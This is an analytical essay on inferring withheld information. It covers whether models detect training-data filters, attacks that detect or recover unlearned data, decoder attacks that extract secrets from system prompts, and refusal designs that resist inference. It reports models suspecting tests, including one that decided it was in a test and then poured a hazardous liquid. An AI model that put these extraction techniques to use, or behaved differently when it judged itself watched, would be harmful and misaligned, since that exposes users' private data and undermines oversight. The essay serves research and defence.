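A model that could accurately identify the gaps in its knowledge could compare them with these patterns. Suppose it knows the titles of ten often-cited papers on one subject but none of their contents. Suppose also that it would lack any given paper's contents 95% of the time if the developer had filtered the subject, and 40% of the time otherwise, since many papers are behind paywalls. Each gap then has a likelihood ratio of 95/40, or about 2.4, in favour of filtering. If the ten gaps were independent, the combined ratio would be about 5,700. But if a single publisher owns all ten papers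 and refused a licence, one ordinary decision explains every gap, and the combined ratio is at most about 2.4.

It is also unclear what the model should compare its knowledge with, as a reader pointed out in reply to *Alignment pretraining could backfire*, a forum post about models that discover how their developers shaped their training data. Availability, quality and budgets affect what goes into every collection of training text, so a model has no obvious standard for what a complete one would contain.

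A gap can closely match a subject without anyone having decided to withhold that subject. Toxicity filters could have removed parts of *Brown v. Board of Education*, which would have left a gap around school desegregation even though nobody wanted to hide the subject. A model could correctly infer that a filter had caused the gap and still be wrong about the filter's purpose.

### Attributing the gap to a choice

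*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) concludes that deployed models lack self-knowledge, and observes that nothing in their training selects for an accurate picture of themselves. However, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites some contrary evidence from an experiment in which a model fine-tuned on insecure code could say that its code was insecure, although nobody had trained it to say so. That model was describing a habit it had acquired, and knowledge it never acquired may be harder to report. Describing a habit also falls short of working out who caused it and whether they meant to.

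Models' responses after unlearning also give reason to doubt that a model would infer that information was withheld. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) reports that they most often attribute the gap to their training data or the scope of their knowledge. This explanation is ordinary but wrong in their case, because they learned the material and someone later removed it. The wording may be only a stock phrase, but it gives no sign that the models suspect a deliberate choice.

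A model that inferred that information had been withheld would have to guess why, and would probably rely on what it already believed, as Szilard did with the Columbia telegram. The reason for leaving out instructions for making a weapon is obvious, but there are several possible reasons for leaving out text about the supervision of AI. The developer may distrust the model, or may just want test results that don't depend on what the model has read about tests.

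Models sometimes speculate about the purposes of the people testing them. *SayDo* (2026) tests the safety of models that control robots. In hazardous tasks with visible reasoning, models appeared to suspect a test 19% of the time when they responded once, and 6% of the time when they acted repeatedly and saw the results. Most of these cases came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. In one task, a model reasoned that the test might be meant to make it refuse, but within a few sentences it reasoned that the test "probably wants the pour done", and it poured.

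### Facts that are hard to keep from a capable model

All this evidence comes from existing models, but some of the strongest arguments against hiding information concern much more capable ones. In *Distinguishing test from training*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares considers a plan to keep a superintelligence unsure whether it is still in training, so that it behaves well in case it is. Soares thinks the truth would be too obvious, because the real world is the first place large enough to explain how the AI and its operators came to exist. For example, an AI trained inside Minecraft might wonder why the signs are in English, since nothing in the game explains where the language came from.

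The designers would have to anticipate every such question and supply a false answer consistent with all the others. They could also miss facts that look harmless but reveal the truth in combination. This is the mosaic argument with an AI as the reader. Soares grants that the deception is possible in principle. But it would require tampering with the AI's internal checks as it grew more capable, and anyone who understood its mind well enough to do that could build an AI that didn't need to be deceived.

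Filtering is less demanding than Soares's example because it doesn't require the model to believe anything false. A filtered model can lack information about how people test AI systems without holding any belief that an observation would contradict. But facts that remain in the training data can still point to what is missing. If a model learns that AI companies employ safety researchers, but nothing about what those researchers do, it has a reason to look for an explanation.

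In *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano considers withholding a different kind of information, facts about people. A model trained to answer questions may learn to answer honestly, or it may learn to predict what a human would say, mistakes included. Knowing very little about people would make that prediction harder, which might push the model towards honesty.

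Christiano expects the information to leak anyway, because the things people make reveal something about how they think. Training the model to answer questions also gives it enough information to infer how people understand the world, and filtering documents can't prevent that. Christiano thinks moderate leakage might be fine but is uncomfortable relying on it. More broadly, Christiano worries about "security through obscurity", a safety method that depends on keeping a fixed set of facts from an increasingly sophisticated system. Christiano would rather find methods that work even if the model understands people and its own training well, and would reconsider hiding information only if those methods failed.

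### Papers about the filter

A model may have read about the filter and so not need to infer it from a gap. Chen and colleagues described their filter on Anthropic's public research blog, including which subjects they removed and why. *When Publishing Safety Research Makes AI More Dangerous* points out that developers collect most of the public internet for training, including safety papers and people's reactions to them. A model that learned about its own filter this way could skip all four steps.

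A paper about a model's filter usually appears after the model has finished pretraining, so only later models can learn from it. Those models can't be sure that the same policy applied to them. But if they know that several companies filter weapons research, they should consider it more likely that their own developer does, even before they notice a gap.

To prevent this, a developer would have to filter out the papers about filtering, the reviews, news reports and forum threads that cite them, and any description of this second filter. A single rule can cover all of these, and any further descriptions of the filtering, by removing all text about withholding information from models, including text about the rule itself. Millidge's crudest version would remove some of this text as a side effect, because much of the debate about filtering takes place on the forums it would remove.

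Catching every document that mentions the filter is harder. Suppose there are 2,000 of them and a classifier independently catches each with 99% probability. On average, 20 will get through, and the chance that none does is about two in a billion. Twenty documents among hundreds of billions of tokens may not be enough for a model to learn from. But one sentence is enough to say that a filter exists, while a laboratory procedure takes many details to describe, so a few leftover documents are much more likely to reveal the filter than the procedure.

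The general rule would also create an odd gap in what the model learned. Developers routinely filter training data to remove spam and duplicates, and many accounts of how language models work mention this. A model that could explain every other stage of its training but had no information about filtering might infer that the information had been withheld.

Developers could avoid the regress by not publishing their filters, but then outside researchers couldn't check them. Even if one company kept its filter secret, its model could still read about another company's.

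### What a model might do about it

A model might infer that information was withheld and still behave no differently. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, worries that text depicting AIs as deceptive teaches models to behave that way, and has suggested filtering it out. In *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (published as TurnTrout, 2025), Turner responds to the objection that a smart model would work out that someone had removed, for example, Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Turner accepts that it might, but suspects that it wouldn't then start to act on Bostrom's assumptions about AI. Turner also says that filtering isn't quite hiding, just as a developer who trains a model on more maths than code isn't concealing code to trick the model into being mathematical.

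Millidge's filter is meant to keep a model from knowing certain facts, so it fails if the model works them out. Turner's is meant to avoid teaching the model bad habits, and a model could know that stories about treacherous AIs exist without having picked up a habit from reading thousands of them. Discovering the filter doesn't by itself defeat either purpose. The comparison with maths is weaker on motive, however, because developers who use less code don't usually do so because they fear what code would make the model become.

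Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether such text matters by training models with 6.9 billion parameters and giving them scenarios with one aligned and one misaligned action. These are the rates at which the models chose the misaligned action before any fine-tuning:

| Training data | Scenarios based on articles | Scenarios based on textbooks |
|---|---|---|
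| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus synthetic documents about well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

The synthetic documents covered situations like those in the article scenarios, but the improvement extended to the textbook scenarios, which the documents had not been written for. Combining filtering with the added documents worked about as well as adding the documents alone.

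Tice and colleagues therefore see less reason to filter discussion of AI. They also argue that a filtered model has hardly ever read about an AI making a high-stakes decision, so it probably knows little about why the harmful option is wrong. They cite research in which some exposure to toxic text made models easier to make safe. They still see a case for removing certain material, such as detailed accounts of how people monitor models.

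It is uncertain how much this affects behaviour in realistic settings. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, a model trained on documents about aligned AIs and one trained on documents about misaligned AIs scored about the same in realistic chat and agent tests. In Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, Turner says the effect is still "pretty hypothetical".

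The evidence is also mixed on whether suspecting a test changes what a model does. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the *SayDo* cases where it suspected a test and 39% of those where it didn't. The two other open-weight models also acted unsafely less often when they suspected a test. Yet the researchers concluded that suspicion did not appear to influence outcomes systematically, and the model that poured did so after deciding it was in a test.

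A model with a search tool might instead look for the missing material. A passing mention could supply the search term, and the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could use relevant text once they had it. Further training on unfiltered text would restore the knowledge more lastingly. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026), it largely did so for a model trained without the programming language Rust. But a deployed model can't normally retrain itself.

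Discovering the filter could also lower the model's trust in its developer. *Alignment pretraining could backfire* compares such a model to a child who rebels after learning how much dangerous knowledge their parents hid. The post is mainly about synthetic documents, but it also mentions "holes" that a model might notice in its training data. Its author calls the idea speculative and agrees with critics that the evidence is weak. One critic replies that, for the model to rebel, it would have to understand its situation during pretraining or later recall its training documents in rich detail.

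Missing information should lower a model's trust in its developer only if an untrustworthy developer is more likely than an honest one to have removed it. If honest developers remove weapons research as often as manipulative ones do, its absence has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no reason for suspicion. The absence of criticism of the developer would be a reason for suspicion, because a manipulative developer is more likely to remove it.

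A developer could tell the model what it removed and why, so that the model doesn't discover the omission on its own, but the model might not believe the explanation. In Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*, Lukas Finnveden notes that people control much of what AIs remember and perceive, and already test them with made-up scenarios, so AIs could reasonably distrust what people show them. Finnveden proposes that companies adopt a policy on when they will be honest with AIs, and Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* develops the idea. Such a policy would help only if the model had reason to believe it, and the developer chooses most of the text from which the model could learn whether the developer keeps its word.

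## Traces left by unlearning and by instructions to keep a secret

Sometimes the model is the one withholding information, and an outside observer tries to detect what is missing. For example, a developer may make a model unlearn some material, or put a password in its prompt and tell it to keep the password private. The observer is often a second model trained for the purpose. It can ask the first model thousands of questions and compare the answers, whereas Flyorov could only read what the journals printed.

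Unlearning can reveal that a developer removed something, which item it was, and sometimes the removed text itself. So far, observers have needed more access to the model to learn more of these details.

### What unlearning changes

The most thorough method is exact unlearning, which means training the model again without the unwanted material. That costs too much for large models, so developers mostly use approximate unlearning, which adjusts the finished model. Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, studied methods that look for the parameters with the lowest value of

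forget loss + λ × retain loss

The forget loss is low when the model does badly on the unwanted material, and the retain loss is low when the model still does well on everything else. The number λ sets the balance between them.

The study summarised in Papernotes' *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* tested two unlearning methods, RMU and NPO. According to the summary, RMU pushes the model's internal activations on the unwanted subject towards a fixed random pattern. NPO trains the model to be less likely to give its original answers.

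Unlearning methods often leave the information in place. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* reports that a little fine-tuning can restore a model's original behaviour. Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, could still read information about the forgotten data from models' internal activations. A model that has unlearned material therefore differs from one that never saw it, and an observer can look for the difference.

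### Detecting that a model has unlearned something

Chen, Pal and colleagues used the unlearning methods RMU and NPO to remove hazardous knowledge from four models with 7 to 34 billion parameters. They then trained a small classifier to tell whether a response came from the original or the unlearned version of a model. The classifier could do this easily for questions about the forgotten subject, because the unlearned models often answered them incoherently. The unlearned models still gave fluent answers to general-knowledge questions about other subjects.

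Even so, the classifier could often tell the versions apart. Random guessing would be 50% accurate. According to Papernotes, the classifier was 99% to 100% accurate for Zephyr-7B after NPO, using only the text of the answers. RMU was harder to detect from text. Wizwand's table of the study's results on general-knowledge questions, *RMU Unlearning Detection on MMLU (test)*, lists accuracies of 96% for Yi-34B, 79% for Llama-3.1-8B, 77% for Qwen2.5-14B and 54% for Zephyr-7B. When the classifier also used the models' internal activations, its accuracy was generally above 90%.

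Chen, Pal and colleagues conclude that unlearning is easier to detect in larger models, but their evidence for this trend is weak. Of the four models they tested, detection was easiest in the largest and hardest in the smallest, though it was easier in the smaller of the two middle-sized models than in the larger.

An observer can also combine several responses, but these are probably not independent evidence, because a classifier that misclassifies one response because of the model's style is likely to misclassify others for the same reason.

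When the researchers trained the classifier only on questions about the forgotten subject, its accuracy on general questions to Llama-3.1-8B fell from 79% to 52%. They also had both versions of every model. An observer with a single suspect model would have to borrow a classifier trained on other models, which doesn't always work. Of the four activation-based classifiers listed in Wizwand's *RMU-unlearning detection Qwen2.5-14B (test)*, three scored at least 95% and the fourth scored 49%.

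A trace can also be useful to the developer. *ForgetMark* (2026) proposes making a model unlearn a small set of answers that it originally gave with confidence. If the developer later suspects that another model is a copy, they can ask it the same questions. Consistently low probabilities for those answers are evidence of copying, because an unrelated model would be unlikely to show them.

### Working out what the model unlearned

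In *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks*, Deepak, Mou and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which fact a model had unlearned. They made copies of Llama 2 7B unlearn individual question-and-answer pairs about real or invented people. An observer received one of these copies and five questions, and had to pick the question whose answer the copy had unlearned.

The results, from the authors' manuscript *FUMA*, depended almost entirely on access:

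| What the observer used | Right question picked first |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 20% |
| The model's answers, read by GPT-4 | 22.5% |
| The model's loss, a measure of how unlikely it finds a text | 20% to 23% |
| The size of the gradient | 40.5% |
| The gradient in the added layers compared with the rest | 99% |

The gradient shows how much each parameter would change if someone trained the model on a given question. Unlearning sharply distorts the model around the information it targets, so the gradient is unusually large for questions about that information. Computing the gradient requires the model's weights, which outsiders have only if the developer publishes them.

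The 99% also depends on the unlearning method. The researchers kept the original parameters fixed and trained a small set of added layers, a common way to save computation. An observer who can see those layers separately can tell where the unlearning changed the model. If the developer merged them into the rest of the model before release, the observer could no longer make the comparison, and accuracy would probably be closer to the 40.5% for the plain gradient.

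With separate layers, the attack still picked the right question 98% of the time from 1,000 candidates. It also worked without a list of candidates. The observer first ranked 200 public figures by how likely they were to be the subject, then ranked the questions about the top three. This method found the right question among 2,878 for 27 of 30 models.

More thorough unlearning made the target stand out more. Mou and colleagues trained each model on its target 600 times, because models trained fewer times tended to repeat the original answer. Continuing to 1,000 widened the gap between the target's score and the runner-up's. They compare this to the Streisand effect, in which trying to suppress something draws attention to it. They tested mainly one unlearning method on one model, so other methods or models may not have the same problem.

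One measurement that needed less compute raised accuracy from 20%, using the loss alone, to 49%. For this measurement, the observer also had the original model and subtracted its loss on each question. Some questions are harder for any model, and the subtraction removes most of that difference.

### Comparing a model before and after removal

According to the survey *Machine Unlearning* (2024), researchers in 2021 first used a comparison of a model's outputs before and after unlearning to tell whether a particular record had been removed.

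Exact unlearning leaves no trace in the new model by itself, because that model was retrained without the document and never learned anything from it. But someone who kept the old model can compare the two. If everything else about the training is the same, any systematic difference between them comes from the missing document, so the comparison can isolate what the document contributed. Flyorov similarly compared wartime journals with pre-war ones to see what had disappeared.

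Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, turned this idea into a way of recovering text. To predict the next token of a removed document, they combined the probabilities from the two versions:

log q = log p_new + w × (log p_old − log p_new)

Here q is a token's score, and w is a number above 1 that exaggerates the difference between the versions. With w = 2, the formula becomes q = p_old² / p_new.

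Suppose a hospital's model learned from a patient's record, and the hospital later retrained it without that record. Asked for the patient's diagnosis, the old model gives diabetes a probability of 30% and asthma 20%. The new model gives diabetes 32% and asthma 5%. Someone with only the old model would guess diabetes. Someone with both can score each diagnosis by squaring the old probability and dividing by the new one. Diabetes scores 0.3²/0.32, or 0.28, and asthma scores 0.2²/0.05, or 0.8, so the best guess is now asthma. Asthma scores higher because its probability in the old model came mainly from the removed record, while diabetes was likely even without it.

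The method includes only tokens that were reasonably likely under the old model. Otherwise, a nonsense word whose probability had fallen from one in a million to one in a billion would get a very high score despite being implausible.

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned two models on a set of texts, then did it again without a tenth of them. They assumed that the observer already knew the beginning of each removed text, usually half a sentence, and counted how often the attack completed it exactly:

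| Removed text | Model | New version only | Old version only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | Phi-1.5 | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| News articles | Llama 2 7B | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| Biology papers | Phi-1.5 | 0.9% | 6.9% | 19.2% |
| Invented author biographies | Llama 2 7B | 1.0% | 9.3% | 13.3% |

Almost nothing could be recovered from the retrained models alone. For Llama 2 7B, most of the leak came from the old version, which an observer could have exploited even without the removal. For Phi-1.5, comparing the old and retrained versions more than doubled the number of texts recovered. On invented patient records, starting from details such as a name and birth date, the recovery rate rose from 14% to 21%.

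The final version of *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* limits its claim to cases where observers can get token scores from the model both before and after unlearning. This is realistic for models whose weights anyone can download, because the developer can't recall copies of the earlier version. A company that serves its model only through a website and shows no scores is much less exposed. A developer who filters out the material before training avoids the problem, since there is no earlier version to compare.

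*TRACE* (2026) shows that approximate unlearning can be worse than retraining at hiding the removed text, because the observer doesn't need the beginning of the text to reconstruct it. Each token has its own list of numbers in a model's first layer, and approximate unlearning changes those lists only for tokens in the removed text. The observer can therefore find the text's vocabulary by comparing the weights from before and after unlearning. A search program then assembles these tokens into sentences that are fluent under the old model but unlikely under the new one.

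For Llama 2 7B, this approach reconstructed word for word 90% to 96% of the removed texts about invented authors, depending on which of six unlearning methods had removed them. A search guided only by fluency under the old model recovered at most 29%. The vocabulary trick should be much less useful after full retraining, which changes the lists for nearly every token in the training text.

### A secret in the prompt

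Unlearning tries to remove information from a model, whereas a secret in the context window is left for the model to read, with instructions not to pass it on. An AI personal assistant is in this position when it has access to someone's health records or passwords while writing emails to other people.

Tests of whether an assistant keeps such secrets mostly check whether its reply states or implies them. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, asked whether a reply that passes this check can still reveal the secret. In their inference game, a challenger puts a random secret in the model's system prompt, where developers place standing instructions. An observer sends the model ordinary requests, sees only the text of its replies, and guesses something about the secret, such as its first digit.

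Before the game starts, the observer practises on the same public model. They put secrets of their own in the prompt, so they know the right answers, and learn how the replies vary with the secret. During the game, they choose the value of s that maximises

P(reply 1 | request 1, s) × P(reply 2 | request 2, s) × …

This is Bayes' rule when every secret is equally likely beforehand.

Nobody can list the probability of every possible reply, so the researchers fine-tuned small language models as decoders, which read a reply and give a probability for each possible digit. They trained separate decoders for each of eight commercial models, mostly on replies generated with 1,000 random secrets. They asked the models for things such as lists of random numbers, recipes, quizzes and short stories. When they asked directly for the secret, the models refused all 160 times.

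### What the decoders recovered

These are the best results for each length of secret:

| Digits | Chance of guessing the whole secret | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | Always right on six of the eight models |
| 2 | 1% | Whole secret always right on Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| 4 | 0.01% | Whole secret right 82% of the time on Claude Opus 4.6 and 44% on Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| 8 | 0.000001% | 41% of digits right on Gemini 3.1 Pro, where guessing gives 10% |

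GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast leaked much less. Fairoze and colleagues report that neither exceeded chance for secrets of four or more digits. They also report that the best attack found the first digit of an eight-digit secret more than 30% of the time on every model except GPT-5.4 nano, which suggests that Grok's resistance was incomplete.

The 82% came from recovering the secret one digit at a time. The observer asked for 100 random four-digit numbers and guessed the first digit. If the guess was 7, the next request was for 100 four-digit numbers starting with 7, and so on. Compared with fixed requests, this raised the success rate from 44% to 82% with Claude Opus 4.6 but lowered it from 44% to 23% with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

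All these figures are for the best-performing combination of request and decoder, so a typical attempt would do worse. At two digits, the decoders were also trained on every secret in the test. A real observer could do the same, since there are only 100 possibilities, but this makes the result less impressive than the one for four digits, where the digit-by-digit decoder was trained on none of the tested secrets.

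Lists of numbers with as many digits as the secret leaked the most information about it. When the secret had two digits, open-ended writing and ordinary conversation leaked nothing detectable.

A single digit was easier to find. The researchers gave six of the models 178 real user requests, then deleted every digit from the replies before analysing them. A decoder that used the meaning of the remaining text identified Claude Opus 4.6's secret digit 61% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Response length was the best clue to GPT-5.4's digit, identifying it 41% of the time. Decoders trained on shuffled answers did no better than chance, so these results weren't an artefact of the method.

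Fairoze and colleagues also tested secrets that aren't numbers. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 some of a user's memories, such as health conditions or court appearances, had it write routine messages, and trained a classifier to tell which memories had been in the prompt. It flagged 64% of the memories that were present and 32% of those that weren't, a likelihood ratio of only 2. With a stricter threshold, it flagged 14% and 2.4%, a ratio of almost 6. A model that looked for mentions of each memory flagged 8.2% of the memories that were present at the same false-alarm rate. In one case the classifier detected that the prompt had included a memory about the user's books on adoption, although Claude's email was about productivity at work. All the memories belonged to one user profile, so the result may not generalise.

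### How avoiding a number reveals it

The researchers' explanation is suppression, meaning that a model told to protect a value systematically avoids it. For a secret of N digits, they measure this as

suppression = 1 − P(secret) / 10⁻ᴺ

where P(secret) is the share of the model's N-digit numbers that are the secret. A model that never names its secret has a suppression of 1, and one that names it as often as chance would predict has a suppression of 0. Models have favourite numbers, but this shouldn't bias the measure. The secrets were random, so a model that ignored them would name them at the chance rate on average, whatever its favourites were.

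Suppose a model picks two-digit numbers evenly from 00 to 99 but never names its secret, 73. An observer asks for random numbers and crosses off each one that appears. After n numbers, the expected count of harmless values that haven't appeared is

99 × (98/99)ⁿ

Suppose a model is told to keep the number 73 secret, so it avoids 73 whenever it is asked for a random number from 1 to 100. Each answer is harmless by itself, but an observer can look for numbers that never appear. If the model chooses uniformly from the other 99 numbers, about 4.7 of them are expected to be missing after 300 answers. The observer then has five or six candidates, including 73, and about a 21% chance of picking the right one. After 700 answers, the expected number of others missing falls to 0.08, and the chance rises to 96%.

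Real models are less consistent. Claude Opus 4.6 had a suppression of 0.63, so it named its two-digit secret about 0.37% of the time instead of 1%. In 1,000 numbers, the secret would appear about four times, while most others would appear about ten times. If the other numbers were equally common, about three of them would also appear four times or fewer by chance, so counting alone would only narrow the secret down to a few candidates.

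The observer can also find the first digit of a longer secret, which avoiding one exact value can't explain. If a model avoided only 7381 among the 10,000 four-digit numbers, the share starting with 7 would fall from 10% to 9.99%, a change too small to detect in a list of 100. Models must therefore also change how often they use numbers that resemble the secret, or alter their replies in some other way that the decoder can learn.

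The evidence for suppression is good but limited. Across the eight models, the rankings by suppression and by leakage had a correlation of 0.95, where 1 means identical order. But this mostly reflects the difference between models that leak and models that barely do. Among the three leaky models of the eight, the correlation fell to 0.50, though three models are too few for that figure to be meaningful. Claude Opus 4.6 suppressed its secret less than GPT-5.4 did (0.63 against 0.69) but leaked more.

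A better test put other numbers of the same length in the prompt, with only one marked as secret. With two-digit numbers, the decoder recovered the protected number 38% of the time for Claude Opus 4.6 and 54% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It recovered the others about as often as chance, so being in the prompt was not enough to reveal a number. With four-digit numbers, it recovered the whole secret only 1.4% and 2.3% of the time, respectively. Those rates are still far above chance but much lower than 82%, and a real assistant's prompt usually contains many numbers.

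### When firmer instructions leak more

If models leak because they avoid the secret, telling them more forcefully to protect it could make things worse. Fairoze and colleagues trained decoders on replies given under their standard instruction, then used them on replies given under others. These are the shares of digits they got right for two-digit secrets, where guessing gives 10%:

| Model | Long formal policy | Standard instruction | "Keep it private" | Confidential memory file |
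|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64% | 43% | 5% | 4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62% | 42% | 17% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26% | 11% | 1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 30% | 23% | 24% | 7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68% | 70% | 69% | 66% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 6% | 5% | 5% | 4% |

The formal policy, which forbade the model to output, paraphrase or encode the number or to confirm guesses about it, leaked the most on four models. The wording made little difference for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which avoided its secret number almost completely in every case.

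The low figures are harder to interpret than the high ones. A decoder may fail on a casually worded prompt because the model has stopped leaking, or because it leaks in a way the decoder wasn't trained on. Claude Opus 4.6 showed almost no suppression under casual wording, which supports the first explanation for that model. The test also used only ten secrets, so small differences between the percentages don't mean much.

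For the attack to work, the observer must know how long the secret is, because the decoder produces a fixed number of digits. The prompt must also specify the value to protect, such as a PIN, since a general request for discretion gives the model no particular number to avoid. The observer also needs to know which model they are dealing with, although decoders partly worked on models they weren't trained for. Fairoze and colleagues also showed that an active attacker can extract longer numbers by writing requests designed to make the model encode its secret.

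### Secret words in stories

Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, found a similar effect with words. They gave models a secret word such as "violin" or "patience" and asked for a short story. The secret word never appeared in any story. A reader, usually the same model, then saw two stories written with different secrets and had to say which story went with a given word. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

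| Writer | Told not to mention or hint at the word | Told to avoid anything associated with it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | 79% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 25% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 78% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71% | 26% |
| Grok 4 | 64% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% | 21% |
| GPT-5.4 | 42% | 9% |

With the milder instruction, most models wrote stories that were closer to the secret word. Claude Sonnet 4.6, keeping "violin" secret, described a stringed instrument and a bow. The stronger instruction had the opposite effect, and Claude Opus 4.6 hid "patience" by writing about a man who smashes plates and drives too fast. The reader then usually chose the other story, because it seemed closer to the word.

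Answers that are wrong 91% of the time are as informative as answers that are right 91% of the time, but only to an observer who knows to reverse them. When Holtzman and West told readers to look for topics that the writer had conspicuously avoided, accuracy rose to 60% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 70% for Grok 4, but stayed below 50% for the other models tested. The stronger instruction did hide the word from readers who had no candidates to choose from. With up to 20 guesses, they named it in 45 of 210 trials under the milder instruction and in only 2 of 210 under the stronger one.

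To look for the cause inside the models, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, told Llama-3.1-8B and other models to avoid certain concepts, then trained simple classifiers to detect those concepts in the models' internal activations. The classifiers still detected concepts that the models never mentioned, including ones that the instruction described without naming. This makes sense, because a model has to process an instruction to follow it. But detecting a concept inside the model doesn't prove that it affects the output. Holtzman and West found no leakage in stories by Llama-3.1-8B, but Ramnauth and Scassellati did find some when they measured how close the model's text was in meaning to the forbidden concept.

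The two studies of secrets in prompts seem to disagree about the effect of secrecy instructions. In Fairoze and colleagues' tests, firmer wording often increased leakage. In the story tests, four models were 97% to 100% readable when given a word without being told to hide it, and asking them not to mention it reduced this for all four. One explanation that fits both results is that a word in the prompt makes a story more related to it, and an instruction to hide the word makes the story less related. The secret shows whenever one effect is stronger than the other. A random two-digit number may have little effect on a list of numbers, so almost any effect of the instruction to hide it is visible.

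Short jokes showed no leakage in the same test, because models told much the same joke whatever the secret was. But Claude Opus 4.6 told a joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secret words. It told a joke about a library for the other four and whenever it had no secret. An observer who knew this could take the atoms joke as a sign that Claude was keeping a secret. However, the prompts without a secret were worded differently, which may have changed the joke.

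## Ways of concealing that resist inference, and what they cost

When models told a short joke while hiding a secret word, most of them told much the same joke whatever the word was, so a reader learned nothing about the word from the joke. The same condition applies to every kind of concealment. What a reader sees reveals nothing about a secret if they would have been equally likely to see it whatever the secret was. For any two possible secrets s and t,

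P(what the reader sees | the secret is s) = P(what the reader sees | the secret is t)

Every likelihood ratio is then 1, so the reader's odds don't change. The reader may still guess correctly from what they already believed, which concealment can't prevent.

"What the reader sees" covers every clue available to the reader, and not only the gap.

The censor with 1,000 records is a long way from meeting this condition. That censor redacts 45 of the 50 sensitive records, which is 90%, and 2% of the 950 harmless ones. Redacting more harmless records at random helps, but the cost rises quickly:

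| Harmless records redacted | Likelihood ratio of a redaction | Sensitive share of redacted records |
|---|---|---|
| 19 (2%) | 45 | 70% |
| 95 (10%) | 9 | 32% |
| 285 (30%) | 3 | 14% |
| 855 (90%) | 1 | 5% |

The share of redacted records that are sensitive falls to 5%, their share of the whole collection, only if the censor redacts sensitive and ordinary records at the same rate. The first 76 extra redactions of ordinary records cut the likelihood ratio from 45 to 9, while the last 570 cut it only from 3 to 1. The censor could also equalise the rates by redacting just 2% of the sensitive records, but that would leave 49 of them visible.

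Because full equality takes so much to achieve, most practical designs either meet the condition for only one kind of clue or accept a likelihood ratio close to 1.

### Refusing without looking at the answer

A refusal can meet the condition exactly if the decision to refuse doesn't depend on the secret. Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim worked this out in 2005 for databases that answer questions about groups of people but refuse when an answer would reveal one person's value. Shmatikov's lecture slides on their work, *Query Auditing*, give a small example of how an ordinary refusal leaks information.

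Suppose a database holds three secret numbers. An analyst asks for their total, and the program answers 15. The analyst then asks for the largest. If it is 8, the program can safely answer, because the analyst won't know which of the three it is. If it is 5, the answer would reveal all three, since three numbers that are each 5 or less can add up to 15 only if each is exactly 5. So if the program looks at the numbers and refuses only when the answer would reveal them, the analyst can infer from a refusal that all three are 5.

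A simulatable rule uses only what the analyst already knows, which here means the earlier questions and answers. The program checks whether any set of numbers consistent with those answers would make the new answer revealing. Three 5s are consistent with a total of 15, so the program refuses to give the largest number, whatever the numbers are. The analyst could have predicted the refusal, so they learn nothing from it.

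The drawback is that the program also refuses when the numbers are 1, 6 and 8, even though the answer would have been harmless. What it refuses also depends on the order of the questions. If the analyst had asked for the largest number first, the program would have given it and refused to give the total.

A refusal may not reveal a secret until it is combined with a later answer. In another of Shmatikov's examples, the secret numbers lie between 0 and 100, and the program refuses any answer that would reveal one of them to within 1. It refuses to add the first and second, so they are both near 0 or both near 100. Then it gives the sum of the second and third as 50. The second can't be near 100, so the first two are near 0 and the third is near 50.

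The same problem arises when the rule limits probabilities. *Dynamic Enforcement of Knowledge Based Security Policies* considers a program that refuses a question if the answer would lead the questioner to give someone's true age a probability above 15%. If only one age would exceed that limit, the refusal reveals the person's age. The solution is again to check every possible age and refuse if any would exceed the limit. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* (2014) instead proposes calculating what each refusal reveals and taking that into account when deciding whether to answer later questions.

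If a company's language model declines to comment on layoffs in one department, it has to decline for every department, much as an agency has to use a Glomar response consistently. It is safest for separate software with no access to the company's confidential plans to decide which questions to refuse and write the refusals. A model that has read the plans might word its refusals differently depending on what the plans contain.

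### Withholding a whole category

A censor who decides item by item has to read each item first, so the decision depends on what the item contains. Withholding a whole category chosen in advance removes that dependence. In the earlier example, 40 of the 50 sensitive records were in a file of 100 marked "security". Closing the whole file hides those 40 along with 60 harmless records, compared with 855 harmless ones under equal redaction rates. A reader can still suspect any record in the file, but could already do so from the label. The other ten sensitive records remain visible.

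An archive that closes files by category must choose the category before anyone searches the files for secrets. If it closes a file only after finding a secret in it, the closure is evidence that the file contains one.

Withholding information by category also fails when something outside the category is closely related to something inside it. *Preventing Inferences through Data Dependencies on Sensitive Data* (2022) deals with this problem in databases. An employer who hides everyone's salary but shows their pay grade has hidden very little, and would have to hide the grade too.

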